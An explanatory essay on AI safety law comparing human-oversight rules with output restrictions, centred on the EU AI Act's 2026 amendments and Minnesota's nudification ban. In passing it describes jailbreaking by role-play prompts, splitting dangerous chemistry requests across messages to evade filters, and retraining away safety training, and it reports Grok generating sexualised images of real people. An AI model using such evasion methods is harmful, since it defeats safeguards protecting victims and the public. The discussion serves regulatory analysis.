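# Human oversight and output restrictions in AI safety law

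## The two approaches and the laws that use them

A law meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer can require human oversight or impose an output restriction. Human oversight is supervision of a system by people who can understand, disregard, override or stop it. An output restriction forbids a system to produce a described kind of text, image, code or other output, or penalises those who let it. The European Union's AI Act contains both. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026, postponed the Act's oversight duties to 2027 and 2028 and added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on two kinds of sexual material.

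A bank might use software to score loan applications. An applicant who spent most of last year on parental leave gets a low score because their income fell, but a loan officer reads the file, sees the reason, and approves the loan anyway. This decision is an override, and a law that requires the bank to give the officer the knowledge and authority to make it is a human-oversight rule. Under such a law, the software may still give a low score, but a person reviews it before the bank decides on the loan.

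Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague to an image generator and asks for the same picture without the clothes. Under an output restriction, the generator must not produce it. The legislature has already decided this for every such request, so the company doesn't weigh the merits of each one. The company's job is to make the refusal work, with safeguards such as refusal training (teaching the model to decline) or a filter that checks each image before the user sees it.

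### In, on and over the loop

Engineers describe how closely a person oversees a system by the person's position relative to the "loop", the system's repeated cycle of taking in data, deciding and acting. At a bank with a person in the loop, a loan officer approves each decision before it takes effect. With a person on the loop, the software accepts and refuses applicants by itself while the officer watches and intervenes when something looks wrong. With a person over the loop, a manager sets goals, such as a ceiling on defaults, and reviews the monthly totals without seeing individual applications.

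*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes several ways these arrangements fail. A person in the loop who only approves what the computer has already worked out provides little more than "a veneer of human oversight". A person on the loop helps only if they understand the outputs and have time to act before the harm occurs. Hospital infusion pumps have fixed dose ranges and staff who monitor them continuously, but alert fatigue still leads to failures. The paper also lists weaknesses of having a human "above the loop", a role similar to that of the manager with the monthly totals, including institutional inertia and slow response. Totals can also hide bad individual decisions, since a bank can meet its target for defaults while its software turns away the wrong people.

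### Overseeing a system and controlling it

Lawyers and engineers often treat "oversight" and "control" as synonyms. Manheim and Homewood think this is harmful, because a statute that requires oversight without defining it leaves standards bodies to guess what would satisfy it. They use "control" to mean action taken before or during operation, at the working level, to prevent a failure. They use "oversight" to mean action taken after the fact, or at the level of policy and management, to detect failures, repair the damage or give people a reason to be more careful next time. Part of this distinction comes from research on company boards, where control means "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight means watching what other people do.

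Oversight in this sense can be preventive, as in red-teaming, where testers try to make a system fail before its release. But a flaw they find can still cause failures until someone fixes it, so preventive oversight must always be followed by a control.

By this test, the loan officer who reverses a score before the bank writes to the applicant is exercising control, while an auditor who reviews last quarter's refusals and reopens the bad ones is exercising oversight. The image generator's refusal training and filter are also controls, and a regulator who later fines the company is exercising oversight. The legal distinction between human oversight and output restrictions therefore doesn't match the academic distinction between oversight and control. Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, includes the power to stop a system while it runs, which counts as control in Manheim and Homewood's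 scheme.

No legislature has to adopt the proposed terminology, but it helps identify a real drafting mistake. If a rule merely requires somebody to "oversee" credit scoring, a bank could hold a quarterly review and call that compliance. The review might improve next year's scores, but to help an applicant who needs the money now, the rule would also have to give someone the power and time to act before the bank sends the refusal.

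The boundary also depends on what counts as the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. One can describe it as a line and an inspector who oversees it, or as one system with a person in the loop. Chatbots raise the same question when the underlying model can produce a forbidden output but later training or instructions hold it back. Manheim and Homewood count the whole assembly as the system. On that view, a user who retrains the model to remove its safety training has defeated an existing control, and a provider accused of lacking safeguards would want to make that argument.

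They also say plainly that meaningful supervision is sometimes impossible, and that a company can't show it exists just by pointing to a human in the loop. The company has to argue that its arrangement is good enough for the particular risk. Where no better measure is available, they suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose reviewers look at half of a bank's decisions, notice 60% of the mistakes in that half, and correct 90% of the mistakes they notice. They correct 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 27%, of all mistakes, so nearly three quarters remain even though none of the three rates looks especially bad alone.

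### The structure of the AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its duties fall on either the provider, which develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service, or the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. A software firm that sells a credit-scoring tool is a provider, and the bank that buys it is a deployer. A bank that builds a tool for itself is both.

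The duties depend on the level of risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists four levels. The top level is made up of the practices that Article 5 prohibits. There are now nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of facial images. The first eight mostly describe a use of AI or a way of gathering data. The EU added the ninth in 2026. It describes a system's output, and it covers using AI to undress the colleague's photograph.

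Next come high-risk systems, which the Act permits subject to detailed duties, human oversight among them. A system can become high-risk by either of two routes:

- Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing whether someone should get a loan.
- Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, including those on toys and medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a check by an outside body before sale.

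Below these are systems that carry transparency duties, such as marking images as artificial, and then the large remainder that the Act hardly touches.

The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini. Because these models can serve many purposes, the Act regulates them by capability instead of by use. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product that someone builds around it. Articles 5 and 14 cover systems, so a drafter who replaces "system" with "model" changes who must comply.

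### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Regulation 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, left this structure standing and moved the dates.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Bans on two kinds of sexual material | none | 2 December 2026 |
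| High-risk systems by use (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new bans cover realistic intimate material depicting an identifiable person without that person's consent, and child sexual abuse material. Providers may not market a system for producing such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Deployers may not use a system to make it. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, with national market surveillance authorities as the main enforcers. However, the Commission's AI Office generally has exclusive competence where one company or group develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. This would include an image tool that a chatbot company builds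 on its own model.

The Omnibus also clarified a grace period for older products. If a high-risk system is on the market before the new start date for its duties, those duties apply only once its design changes significantly after that date. If one unit was lawfully sold before the start date, the grace period also covers later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The grace period does not apply to Article 5, which contains the output bans.

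The image generator's provider risks a heavy fine from December 2026. But the Act's human oversight duties will not apply to the bank's credit-scoring software until a year later, and possibly much later if the vendor does not change the design.

### Reasons for the delay, and the objections

In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to apply the law. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. Without such a standard, the provider must work out what a broad duty such as human oversight requires, and then persuade an authority that its interpretation is correct.

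According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a revised one of August 2025. One harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

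The output bans took effect without such a wait, a little over four months after publication, although the phrase "reasonable and adequate" safeguards also needs technical detail. The preamble lists examples, from data cleaning to content filters, and ties adequacy to the state of the art. One could read this as proof that the EU can apply an open-ended duty without a finished standard when it wants to. The comparison is only partly fair, since high-risk providers must also assess their systems against a set of requirements before sale, in some cases with an outside body that may not yet exist.

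European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, opposed the package outright, together with Amnesty International, Access Now and others. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that the delay gives harmful systems more time to reach people without the full safeguards, and that the grace period rewards providers for rushing products to market before the deadline. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, had already warned in April that some sensitive systems might stay outside the rules permanently. The final text supports this concern, at least for products that never change. But much software changes, and a vendor that redesigns its scoring model in 2028 may then have to comply. How many systems escape the rules will depend on what authorities count as a significant change.

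EDRi also objects to the Omnibus's weaker AI literacy duty. The original Act obliged providers and deployers to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the Omnibus, they need only take measures to support its development, with no guaranteed level for any individual. This bears directly on oversight because a loan officer who does not understand an AI system's score is badly placed to overrule it.

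Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, comes at the delay from the opposite side. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act overburdens high-risk systems and that its faults lie in design, which new dates cannot mend. The standards are supposed to work across fields as unlike as healthcare and policing, so a version that suits one may be close to useless in another. Outside bodies qualified to assess products under several EU laws at once are scarce. A provider waiting for a standard in 2026 may still be waiting in December 2027. (She counts the delay as seventeen months and EDRi as fifteen; the dates give sixteen.)

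A campaign network that finds the Act too weak and a scholar who finds it too burdensome agree that postponement does little for legal certainty. The record so far supports them. Even the Commission's guidance on plans for monitoring high-risk systems after release is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the first postponed duties begin.

Raposo and EDRi disagree about the bans. Raposo's Verfassungsblog essay praises the ban on intimate imagery as a good rule that closes a real gap. EDRi accepts that the harms are severe but objects that legislators rushed the text through in a supposedly technical file, bypassing the Act's procedure for reviewing prohibitions. It also fears overblocking (refusing or removing lawful outputs to stop unlawful ones) and liability for providers when other people misuse their general-purpose systems. In the preamble, the European Parliament and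 Council defend the bans as closely tailored, because they require only reasonable measures from providers whose systems have other purposes. Whether that is enough to prevent the problems EDRi fears depends on the wording and on how authorities apply it.

### The drafter's decisions

Anyone who has to write a rule of this sort, or judge one, faces a series of decisions, roughly in this order:

1. Choose the approach that fits the harm: an output restriction, human oversight, or some of each.
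2. For a restriction, describe the forbidden output precisely, and decide whether the provider answers for every instance of it or only for lacking reasonable safeguards.
3. Check the restriction against the constitutional protection of speech.
4. Set how well the system must withstand errors and deliberate attack, and the tests it must pass before release.
5. For oversight, name the overseer and spell out the powers, training and time that go with the job. Here the drafter needs to know how often human overseers actually catch errors, and whether the system acts too fast for anyone to follow.
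6. Decide who watches the system once it is in use, which failures they must report, and who can order a correction.

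## Deciding which approach fits a given harm

Scholars have made separate general arguments for output restrictions and human oversight. Each argument is convincing for some harms and weak for others, and the reasons it is weak suggest a test for deciding which approach fits a given harm.

### The argument that safety requires output rules

Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), argues that no serious AI safety law can do without output restrictions. Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston, and his article is mainly about whether the US Constitution permits such restrictions. Before he gets to that, he explains why they are needed:

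1. Each of the large dangers arrives as some class of output. A model adds to the risk of a biological attack when it gives a user genetic sequences or laboratory instructions, and to the risk of a cyberattack when it writes code that exploits a vulnerability.
2. As capable models spread, policing everyone who might misuse them becomes harder. It is better to have models that cannot produce the dangerous outputs at all.
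3. The law cannot simply demand safe weights, the numbers inside a trained model that determine what it does. Engineers do not write them. A model acquires them in training, and nobody understands them well enough to say which weights would be safe.
4. Rules on training data do not solve the problem either, because no known way of choosing the data guarantees that the model will learn safe behaviour.
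5. The law therefore has to let developers train a model until it can produce outputs, evaluate those outputs, and attach consequences to what the evaluation finds.

Salib would also attach consequences to fairly mild outputs, such as instructions for making tear gas or rat poison, both much less dangerous than the nerve agent VX. His reason is that users can jailbreak a model, which means wording a prompt so that the model ignores its safety training, for instance by asking it to play a criminal. GPT-4 had extensive safety engineering before its release, but users quickly found ways around it. A model that explains how to make tear gas in a test may explain how to make something worse once millions of people are trying to jailbreak it.

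The legal consequences would vary with the danger. If a model regularly produced highly dangerous outputs, the law could forbid its release or even require its destruction. If it only occasionally produced mildly harmful ones, the developer might just be liable for each one. Salib wants rules before release as well as liability afterwards, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit would not deter it enough. He also expects output rules to push companies into safety research, much as emissions standards push carmakers towards efficiency without requiring a particular engine.

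### Which premises hold

Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, bears on the third step. Salib mentions it but describes progress as slow and limited. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is more hopeful. It cites research suggesting that developers may prevent harmful answers more effectively by changing how a model represents harmful behaviour internally than by training it on human ratings. It also says that interpretability could eventually help to assess how easily people could misuse a model. To the extent that this works, the claim that "nobody can read the weights" needs qualifying, and a regulator could ask for evidence about a model's internal calculations as well as its answers.

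Better interpretability would weaken Salib's claim that the law must work through outputs, but the rest of the argument would hold. Developers would still get their weights by training, and their choice of data would still not guarantee how the model behaves. A law about a model's internals would also need a list of dangerous things to look for. That list would mostly describe outputs, so lawmakers would still have to say which outputs are unacceptable.

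In his fourth step, Salib rejects data rules because they cannot guarantee safety, but output tests cannot guarantee it either. Testers try a limited number of prompts, and jailbreaks work because users find prompts that the testers missed. No method can guarantee safety, but data rules can still be useful if the standard is a worthwhile reduction in risk. The preamble to the EU's Digital Omnibus includes data cleaning among its examples of safeguards against forbidden images.

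The proposal about milder outputs also needs a qualification, because a regulator can treat such an output as a warning sign only after finding out which requests the developer trained the model to refuse. When a model explains how to make rat poison, its safety training may have failed, or the developer may have decided that the information was harmless, and the answer looks the same in both cases. Once the regulator knows what the model should refuse, asking for mild outputs is an easy and fairly safe way to test whether refusals hold. A general ban on these outputs would mostly inconvenience people with legitimate uses for the information, such as pest controllers and chemistry teachers.

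A biased credit score is an output, just as a recipe for a nerve agent is, but a law cannot usefully forbid an output that nobody can identify. Salib lists discrimination as a danger and describes it as a model that professes and acts on racist attitudes. A reader can spot a racist sentence, but nobody can tell from one low credit score that the software is biased.

### Leashes and guardrails

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), law professor Cary Coglianese and computer scientist Colton Crum use "guardrail" for a fixed rule that prescribes or forbids a particular design or result. Such rules suit products that change little and go wrong in familiar ways. AI systems, however, change quickly and have uses as varied as driving cars, recommending videos and looking for tumours. One database that the article cites lists over 1,000 risks associated with them. Regulators also tend to know less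 about a system than its developer does. The harmful outputs may be too numerous or too hard to define for a fixed rule to cover, or regulators may have no practical way to monitor them.

A fixed rule can even make things worse. For example, if a law forbade developers to use any data about race, a model could still learn to discriminate through postcodes, which often correlate with race. The developer would then find it harder to check for this discrimination.

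Coglianese and Crum prefer a "leash", known in other fields as management-based regulation. Under this approach, the law requires each firm to work out what could go wrong with its own system, adopt procedures to prevent it, monitor the results and keep revising the plan. Regulators or outside auditors inspect the plan and check that the firm follows it. The AI Act's duty to run a risk-management process for high-risk systems is one example.

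The evidence that this works comes from outside AI. The article cites research that found less toxic air pollution in US states that require firms to plan how they will prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food producers had to adopt hazard plans. These results are encouraging, but public authorities already measure pollution and count illnesses, whereas nobody routinely counts the creditworthy people a bank refuses. A bank's plan could look excellent for years while its software kept wrongly refusing applicants. Coglianese and Crum themselves warn that firms may "go through the motions", writing plans that change nothing, unless somebody audits them.

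Coglianese and Crum's argument is also about managing companies, which is broader than human oversight in the sense of Article 14. A company with a sensible risk plan might put a person beside the machine, or it might decide that a person there would be useless. In one of their examples, a self-driving test car in Arizona in 2018 detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. The car's human overseer was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. This is a good argument for supervising companies, but whether a person can reliably supervise individual outputs is a separate question, which researchers have studied by experiment.

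Coglianese and Crum accept fixed rules for well-specified risks. For example, the law might require a chatbot to provide details of a crisis line when a user asks how to harm themselves. Salib never claims that output rules are enough on their own. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how many harms a legislator can describe precisely enough for a fixed rule.

### Principles and specific rules

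It is tempting to think of output restrictions as strict and of human oversight as flexible. But how specific a rule is and what it regulates are separate choices. Schuett and colleagues use driving as an illustration. "Do not exceed 70 miles per hour" is a specific rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. Drivers know in advance what the specific rule allows, and the police can enforce it cheaply, but specific rules go out of date and encourage people to tick boxes. A principle adapts to circumstances and leaves the method to people who may know more than the legislator. It also costs more to enforce and gives less certainty. A drafter can write either approach in either style:

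| | As a specific rule | As a principle |
|---|---|---|
| Output restriction | The system must not produce a sexual image of an identifiable person. | The provider must take reasonable measures against unlawful sexual images. |
| Human oversight | A named officer must read the file before the bank refuses a loan. | A competent person must be able to supervise the system effectively. |

Schuett and colleagues suggest choosing between the styles by asking whether regulators understand the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and whether companies already have good reasons of their own to do what the public needs. To decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the detail, they suggest asking who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly and whose interests might distort it.

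For the most capable general-purpose models, they recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and independent parties watch closely how developers apply them, and building up the regulators' own expertise. As good practices emerge, the law should probably become more specific. (US nuclear regulation went the other way. It began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s.)

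The advice rests on seven stated assumptions, and the paper says more specific rules might be better if some of them are wrong. One is that only a handful of rich companies are involved, and that they can cope with uncertainty. This does not hold for the many lenders and employers that use high-risk systems. A small lender would probably rather know exactly which loan refusals a person must review. Another is that developers' interests differ from the public's, but the paper says this could favour either principles or specific rules, since a company can interpret a principle loosely or exploit a loophole in a rule.

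The first two questions can also have different answers for the same harm. Legislators understand quite well what is wrong with an intimate deepfake, a realistic fake sexual image of a real person, but the best technical defence against it keeps changing. This suggests that the law should define the forbidden output precisely and set only a general standard for safeguards, as the new EU bans do. Salib's comparison with emissions standards supports the same approach, because those standards also specify the result and leave the choice of engineering open.

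### Regulating data, liability or capability

Some writers would put the weight of the law elsewhere. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, criticised the draft AI Act while the EU institutions were still negotiating it. They gave four objections to human oversight:

- Many systems produce too much for people to check, so reviewers must rely on samples, which easily miss rare failures.
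- People react slowly, and by the time they notice a failure it may be too late.
- Reviewing some material, especially in content moderation, can cause lasting psychological harm.
- It is doubtful that people can judge whether an algorithm works as intended. Experts might do better, but they are expensive and the work is dull.

Suppose ten of the million images a generator produces in a day are unlawful. A reviewer who looks at 1,000 images chosen at random has only about a 1% chance of seeing any of them. Sampling is much better at finding a fault that affects one output in twenty.

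Kretschmer and colleagues would concentrate on the data that goes into a system and on who pays when something goes wrong. They would divide liability according to what caused the problem and whether the system keeps changing after release. If a car park uses software to read number plates, for example, and the country changes the design of its plates, the developer should have to update the software. If somebody gets in with a fake plate, the car park's operator, as deployer, should bear the loss. If a chatbot keeps learning from its users, the developer and deployer should share liability for manipulation, such as users feeding it biased material. For systems that keep changing, Kretschmer and colleagues would replace the Act's high-risk regime with a joint duty to correct unlawful results quickly, which developers could not pass on to their customers by contract.

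A focus on data makes sense for credit scoring, where unrepresentative records can distort a whole class of decisions. It helps less with generated images, because a model can produce harmful ones even when nothing is wrong with its inputs. For example, it can learn anatomy from lawful nudes and faces from holiday photographs, then use both to turn an ordinary picture of a colleague into a fake nude. Quick correction also helps less with images. A bank can reopen a refused application, but nobody can recover every copy of an intimate picture or make strangers forget it.

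Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* begins with a case where correction came too late. News outlets reported that Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, was generating sexualised images of real people, including children. Platforms usually respond to unlawful material by removing the post and punishing the user, on the assumption that the user made the material and the platform only carried it. In this case the platform's own product made the images, and removing them one at a time does not stop it from making more.

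X also blocked certain prompts in some countries. The essay calls this plainly inadequate, because users can disguise their location and someone elsewhere can make an image of a person in Britain. It argues that regulators should govern the capability itself and ask whether a product should have it at all without proportionate controls. It considers the usual defence, that the technology also has legitimate uses, a poor excuse when the harmful use is foreseeable and severe and the company could reduce it with reasonable measures.

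A drafter who adopts this idea has to define "capability". If it means anything a model might do after enough tampering, the rule would probably cover most good image generators, including ones that refuse every improper request. It could instead mean what the product will do when an ordinary user asks. The essay's main complaint is about "trivial prompts", which suggests the second meaning. Such a rule would be very close to the EU's output restriction, which also applies when the system generates the image, whether or not anyone posts it.

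The essay explains well why regulators moved so fast against Grok. They did not have to persuade anyone that child sexual abuse material is harmful, so they could apply existing prohibitions to a new way of producing it. The essay predicts similar scrutiny for models that write malicious software or impersonate people. Agreement on what is harmful will be harder to reach in those cases, since security testers write attack code and actors impersonate people for legitimate reasons.

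Defining a capability by its technical features also risks pushing developers toward other techniques without reducing the harm. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, draw a comparison with EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique. Seed producers instead altered plants with chemicals and radiation, and the resulting crops may be just as risky or more so. Wang and colleagues would accept technical criteria only if a rule about uses and effects is impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs.

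### Why a credit score differs from an image

Wang and colleagues also explain a difference between predictive and generative systems that affects what regulators can test. A predictive system does one task, such as estimating whether a borrower will repay. Its developer trains it on some past cases with known outcomes and tests it on the others. The test shows how often the system is wrong, and another tester with the same data should get the same result.

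A generative system learns patterns in text or images without being built for one particular task. The same model may write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code. There is no single set of correct answers to compare it with, and its scores on general tests may be a poor guide to how it will perform in a particular job. A regulator can therefore learn more from testing a predictive system before release than from testing a generative one.

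For a single output, however, the advantage is often reversed. If two loan applicants both score 540 but only one would repay, the score can't show which. The bank may not find out later either, because it learns whether its borrowers repay but never whether the people it refused would have. A forbidden image, by contrast, can often be recognised on sight, so a filter can stop it without knowing anything about the user's life.

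This is why an output restriction suits many generative systems, while a predictive system more often needs measured error rates and a person who can review the file. The division is only approximate, because banks can also use generative models for lending, and a recommendation to refuse a loan is no easier to judge when it is written in fluent prose. Similarly, an invented quotation in a legal document looks much like a real one. A drafter should therefore consider the output and how it will be used, whatever technology produced it.

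### Four questions

These arguments can be reduced to four questions about a harm:

1. **Can somebody recognise the harm from the output alone?** If so, a filter can stop it. If not, somebody needs other information.
2. **Can somebody undo the harm?** If so, appeals and corrections may be enough. If not, the safeguard has to work before the output takes effect.
3. **How many outputs are there?** A person can read dozens of files a day, but nobody can inspect millions of images.
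4. **Does context decide whether the output is lawful?** If the same output is lawful for one person and unlawful for another, a simple ban will catch both.

An output restriction fits best when the harm is visible and irreversible, the outputs are numerous and context matters little. Human oversight fits best when the opposite is true. The questions help to choose the kind of rule, but they do not show whether a harm is serious enough to need one. Here is how they apply to four cases:

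| Case | Visible in the output? | Reversible? | Number of outputs | Does context decide? | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate deepfake | Mostly | No | Very large | Only through consent | Output restriction |
| Refused loan | No | Often, if quick | Moderate | Yes | Human oversight and statistical checks |
| Instructions for a toxic chemical | Usually | No | Many requests, few dangerous | For milder substances | Restriction on the most dangerous |
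| AI agent's bank transfer | Rarely | Sometimes | From a few to thousands | Yes | Fixed limits and human approval |

Intimate deepfakes are the easiest case, although the picture does not show whether the person agreed to it. A provider can deal with this by refusing every request to undress a photograph of a real person. Some people who had consent will be refused a picture, but wrongly allowing one could harm the victim for years. There would be too many images for employees to approve each one, and the work would expose them to the psychological harm that Kretschmer and colleagues describe. People are still useful for handling complaints and finding what the filter misses.

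When software refuses a loan, a person needs to review the decision and look for facts the software did not consider, such as parental leave that explains an applicant's low income. A bank can usually have staff review all its refusals, or at least the borderline ones. It has to reverse wrong refusals quickly, though, because a house sale may fall through while the applicant waits.

A loan officer is much less likely to notice a pattern. If the software takes a few points off the score of every applicant from one district, each refusal may look reasonable on its own. The bank can find this fault only by comparing results across groups, and Wang and colleagues' account of predictive systems suggests that such comparisons are practical. A law that required only human review would help the applicant on parental leave but could easily leave the penalty on the district undetected.

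The right approach to requests for instructions involving a toxic chemical depends on how severe the harm could be. If the chemical's main use is to kill many people, hardly any member of the public has a good reason to ask a chatbot for a method. The knowledge can't be withdrawn once a user has it, so the restriction has to work before the answer appears. Facts about a household pesticide, however, may help a farmer, a worried parent or a poisoner, and refusing all three would block many legitimate requests for little gain in safety.

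The first question is also harder here than with images. A user can divide a dangerous project into several requests that each look like ordinary chemistry. A filter that checks one answer at a time may allow all of the answers, so the provider may have to consider the whole conversation. Human experts can help set the boundary and examine suspicious cases, but they cannot read every chemistry question before the model answers it.

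**The bank transfer** involves an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating other software. A company might use one to pay its suppliers. Suppose the agent receives an invoice for €40,000 with new account details and prepares the payment. The payment instruction would look the same whether the invoice was honest or fraudulent, so judging it requires other facts, such as whether the supplier really changed banks. If the invoice is fraudulent, the company may recover the money by acting within hours, or it may lose it permanently.

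Two of the answers point towards human oversight, but a busy agent could make that impractical. If it prepares 2,000 payments a day, a person who has to approve them all will probably stop reading them. The output does at least show the amount and whether the account is new, so the drafter could forbid the agent to complete any payment above a set sum, or any payment to a new account, until a person has confirmed it. If 20 payments a day need confirmation and each takes ten minutes to check, the work takes a little over three hours. That leaves time to telephone the supplier on a number the company already had. A limit on the daily total for each account would stop a fraudster from dividing €40,000 into small payments that nobody checks.

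## Writing a restriction on outputs

In 2026 the EU and the US state of Minnesota each passed an output restriction against intimate deepfakes. Both laws target the same kind of picture, but they differ on almost every choice a drafter has to make: which output to forbid, whom to hold liable, how much care to demand, what to exempt and how large a fine to set.

The Digital Omnibus added the EU's rule to Article 5 of the AI Act. Minnesota's rule is in the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* (HF 1606), which took effect on 1 August 2026. According to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*, no other state had banned the technology outright, and earlier laws had mostly penalised the people who made or shared the images. Grok's developer, xAI, sued, and a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law in October (MPR News, *U.S. appeals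 court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

### The Grok images

Around the start of 2026, X let its users edit pictures with Grok and post the results with one click. One study estimated that about 65% of the images from the next 11 days were photorealistic and sexualised, a total of 3 million, or 190 a minute. About 23,000 of them showed children. RAINN, an organisation that campaigns against sexual violence, gave these estimates to Minnesota legislators, and the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes them in defence of the law.

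The abuse is older than Grok. Three women told a Minnesota House committee that a trusted friend had made fake pornography of them and dozens of others. One learned in June 2024 that he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account. Another missed two months of work and went into debt.

Grok made it much easier to create fake nude images, and it changed the kind of product legislators had to deal with. A law can ban "nudify" apps by their purpose, which is to undress people in images, but such a ban would miss an image tool inside a large social network, which has many innocent uses. The EU ban covers both kinds of product. *Criar nudez falsa com IA já é ilegal na Europa* (Simões, 2026) presents the Grok controversy as the explanation for the ban.

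### The forbidden output

The first EU ban covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. The European Parliament and Council list the intimate parts in the preamble as the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. They also explain that "realistic" refers to the person and not the scene, so a lifelike nude of a real person standing on the moon would count but a cartoon of that person would not.

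Minnesota defines "nudify" as altering or generating an image or video to show an intimate part that the original image or video of an identifiable individual did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the intimate part belongs to that individual.

The Minnesota definition is narrower in some ways. It does not cover audio, or a fake sex scene in which no intimate part is visible. It also uses the word "original", so if a user types a celebrity's name without uploading anything, the company might argue that there was no original image to compare with the new one.

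The definition is much wider in another way, because HF 1606 borrows its meaning of "intimate part" from the state's sexual assault law, which includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. That list makes sense for unwanted touching but works badly for pictures, since swimming trunks can leave the inner thigh bare. According to TechSpot, xAI complained that the law could cover images of shirtless men and harmless pictures of people in swimwear.

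The Minnesota Attorney General's reply partly confirms this. He distinguishes a competitive swimmer who chooses to appear in a Speedo from a fully clothed person whom an AI tool depicts in one, and accepts that the ban covers the second picture. A shop that lets customers see themselves in its swimwear might therefore break Minnesota law. The preamble to the EU law expressly exempts try-on applications if they expose no intimate parts or the customer has consented.

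The second EU ban, on child sexual abuse material, takes its definitions from a 2011 directive on the sexual abuse of children. It covers wholly synthetic material because it does not require an identifiable victim, and no consent can make the material lawful. Minnesota's text has no separate clause for children and protects them only when they are identifiable, although other criminal laws also apply.

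### Who is liable

The EU rule applies to a provider only when it markets a prohibited system or puts it into service, so developing the technical capability is still lawful. A deployer is liable only if it uses a system in order to make the forbidden material. For example, an advertising agency that makes shampoo posters with a poorly safeguarded image generator does not break the ban if the generator unexpectedly produces a nude image of the person in the poster, because the image was an accident and the provider was responsible for the safeguards. The agency may be liable if an employee disables the safeguards in order to make such an image.

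The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The ban therefore doesn't cover a man who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a photograph of his colleague, leaving his conduct to criminal law. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the legislation through the European Parliament, told Kitson that the ban was meant to stop such images "at source".

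Minnesota's law also places no restriction on users. Its main prohibition applies to anyone who "owns or controls" a website, application, program or other service. Another clause forbids anyone to advertise or promote a service that nudifies pictures. RAINN told legislators that such apps advertise on mainstream social networks, so this clause is useful. The EU ban has no equivalent, so the European Commission turned to a different law, the Digital Services Act. The Next Web reported that on the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how the apps reached users through their services.

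### The standard of care

A drafter must also decide whether a careful provider is still liable when its system produces a forbidden image. Strict liability makes the provider liable whatever care it took, while a reasonable-safeguards standard makes it liable only if it lacked reasonable and adequate measures against the forbidden output.

Article 5 follows the second approach for any system that has another purpose. An authority would have to work through these steps:

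1. Is making the forbidden material the system's intended purpose? If so, the provider may not market it.
2. If not, is the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, capabilities or features, without significant technical modification? If it is not, the ban does not apply. One freak image that nobody can produce again should not be enough.
3. If it is, does the system have reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the material reliably, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about? If it lacks them, the provider may not market it.

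The preamble gives examples of safeguards:

- cleaning the training data
- training the model to refuse
- safe prompt design and output controls
- checks on prompts while the system runs
- classifying and filtering content
- restrictions on use
- detecting abuse
- letting people report material and acting on their reports

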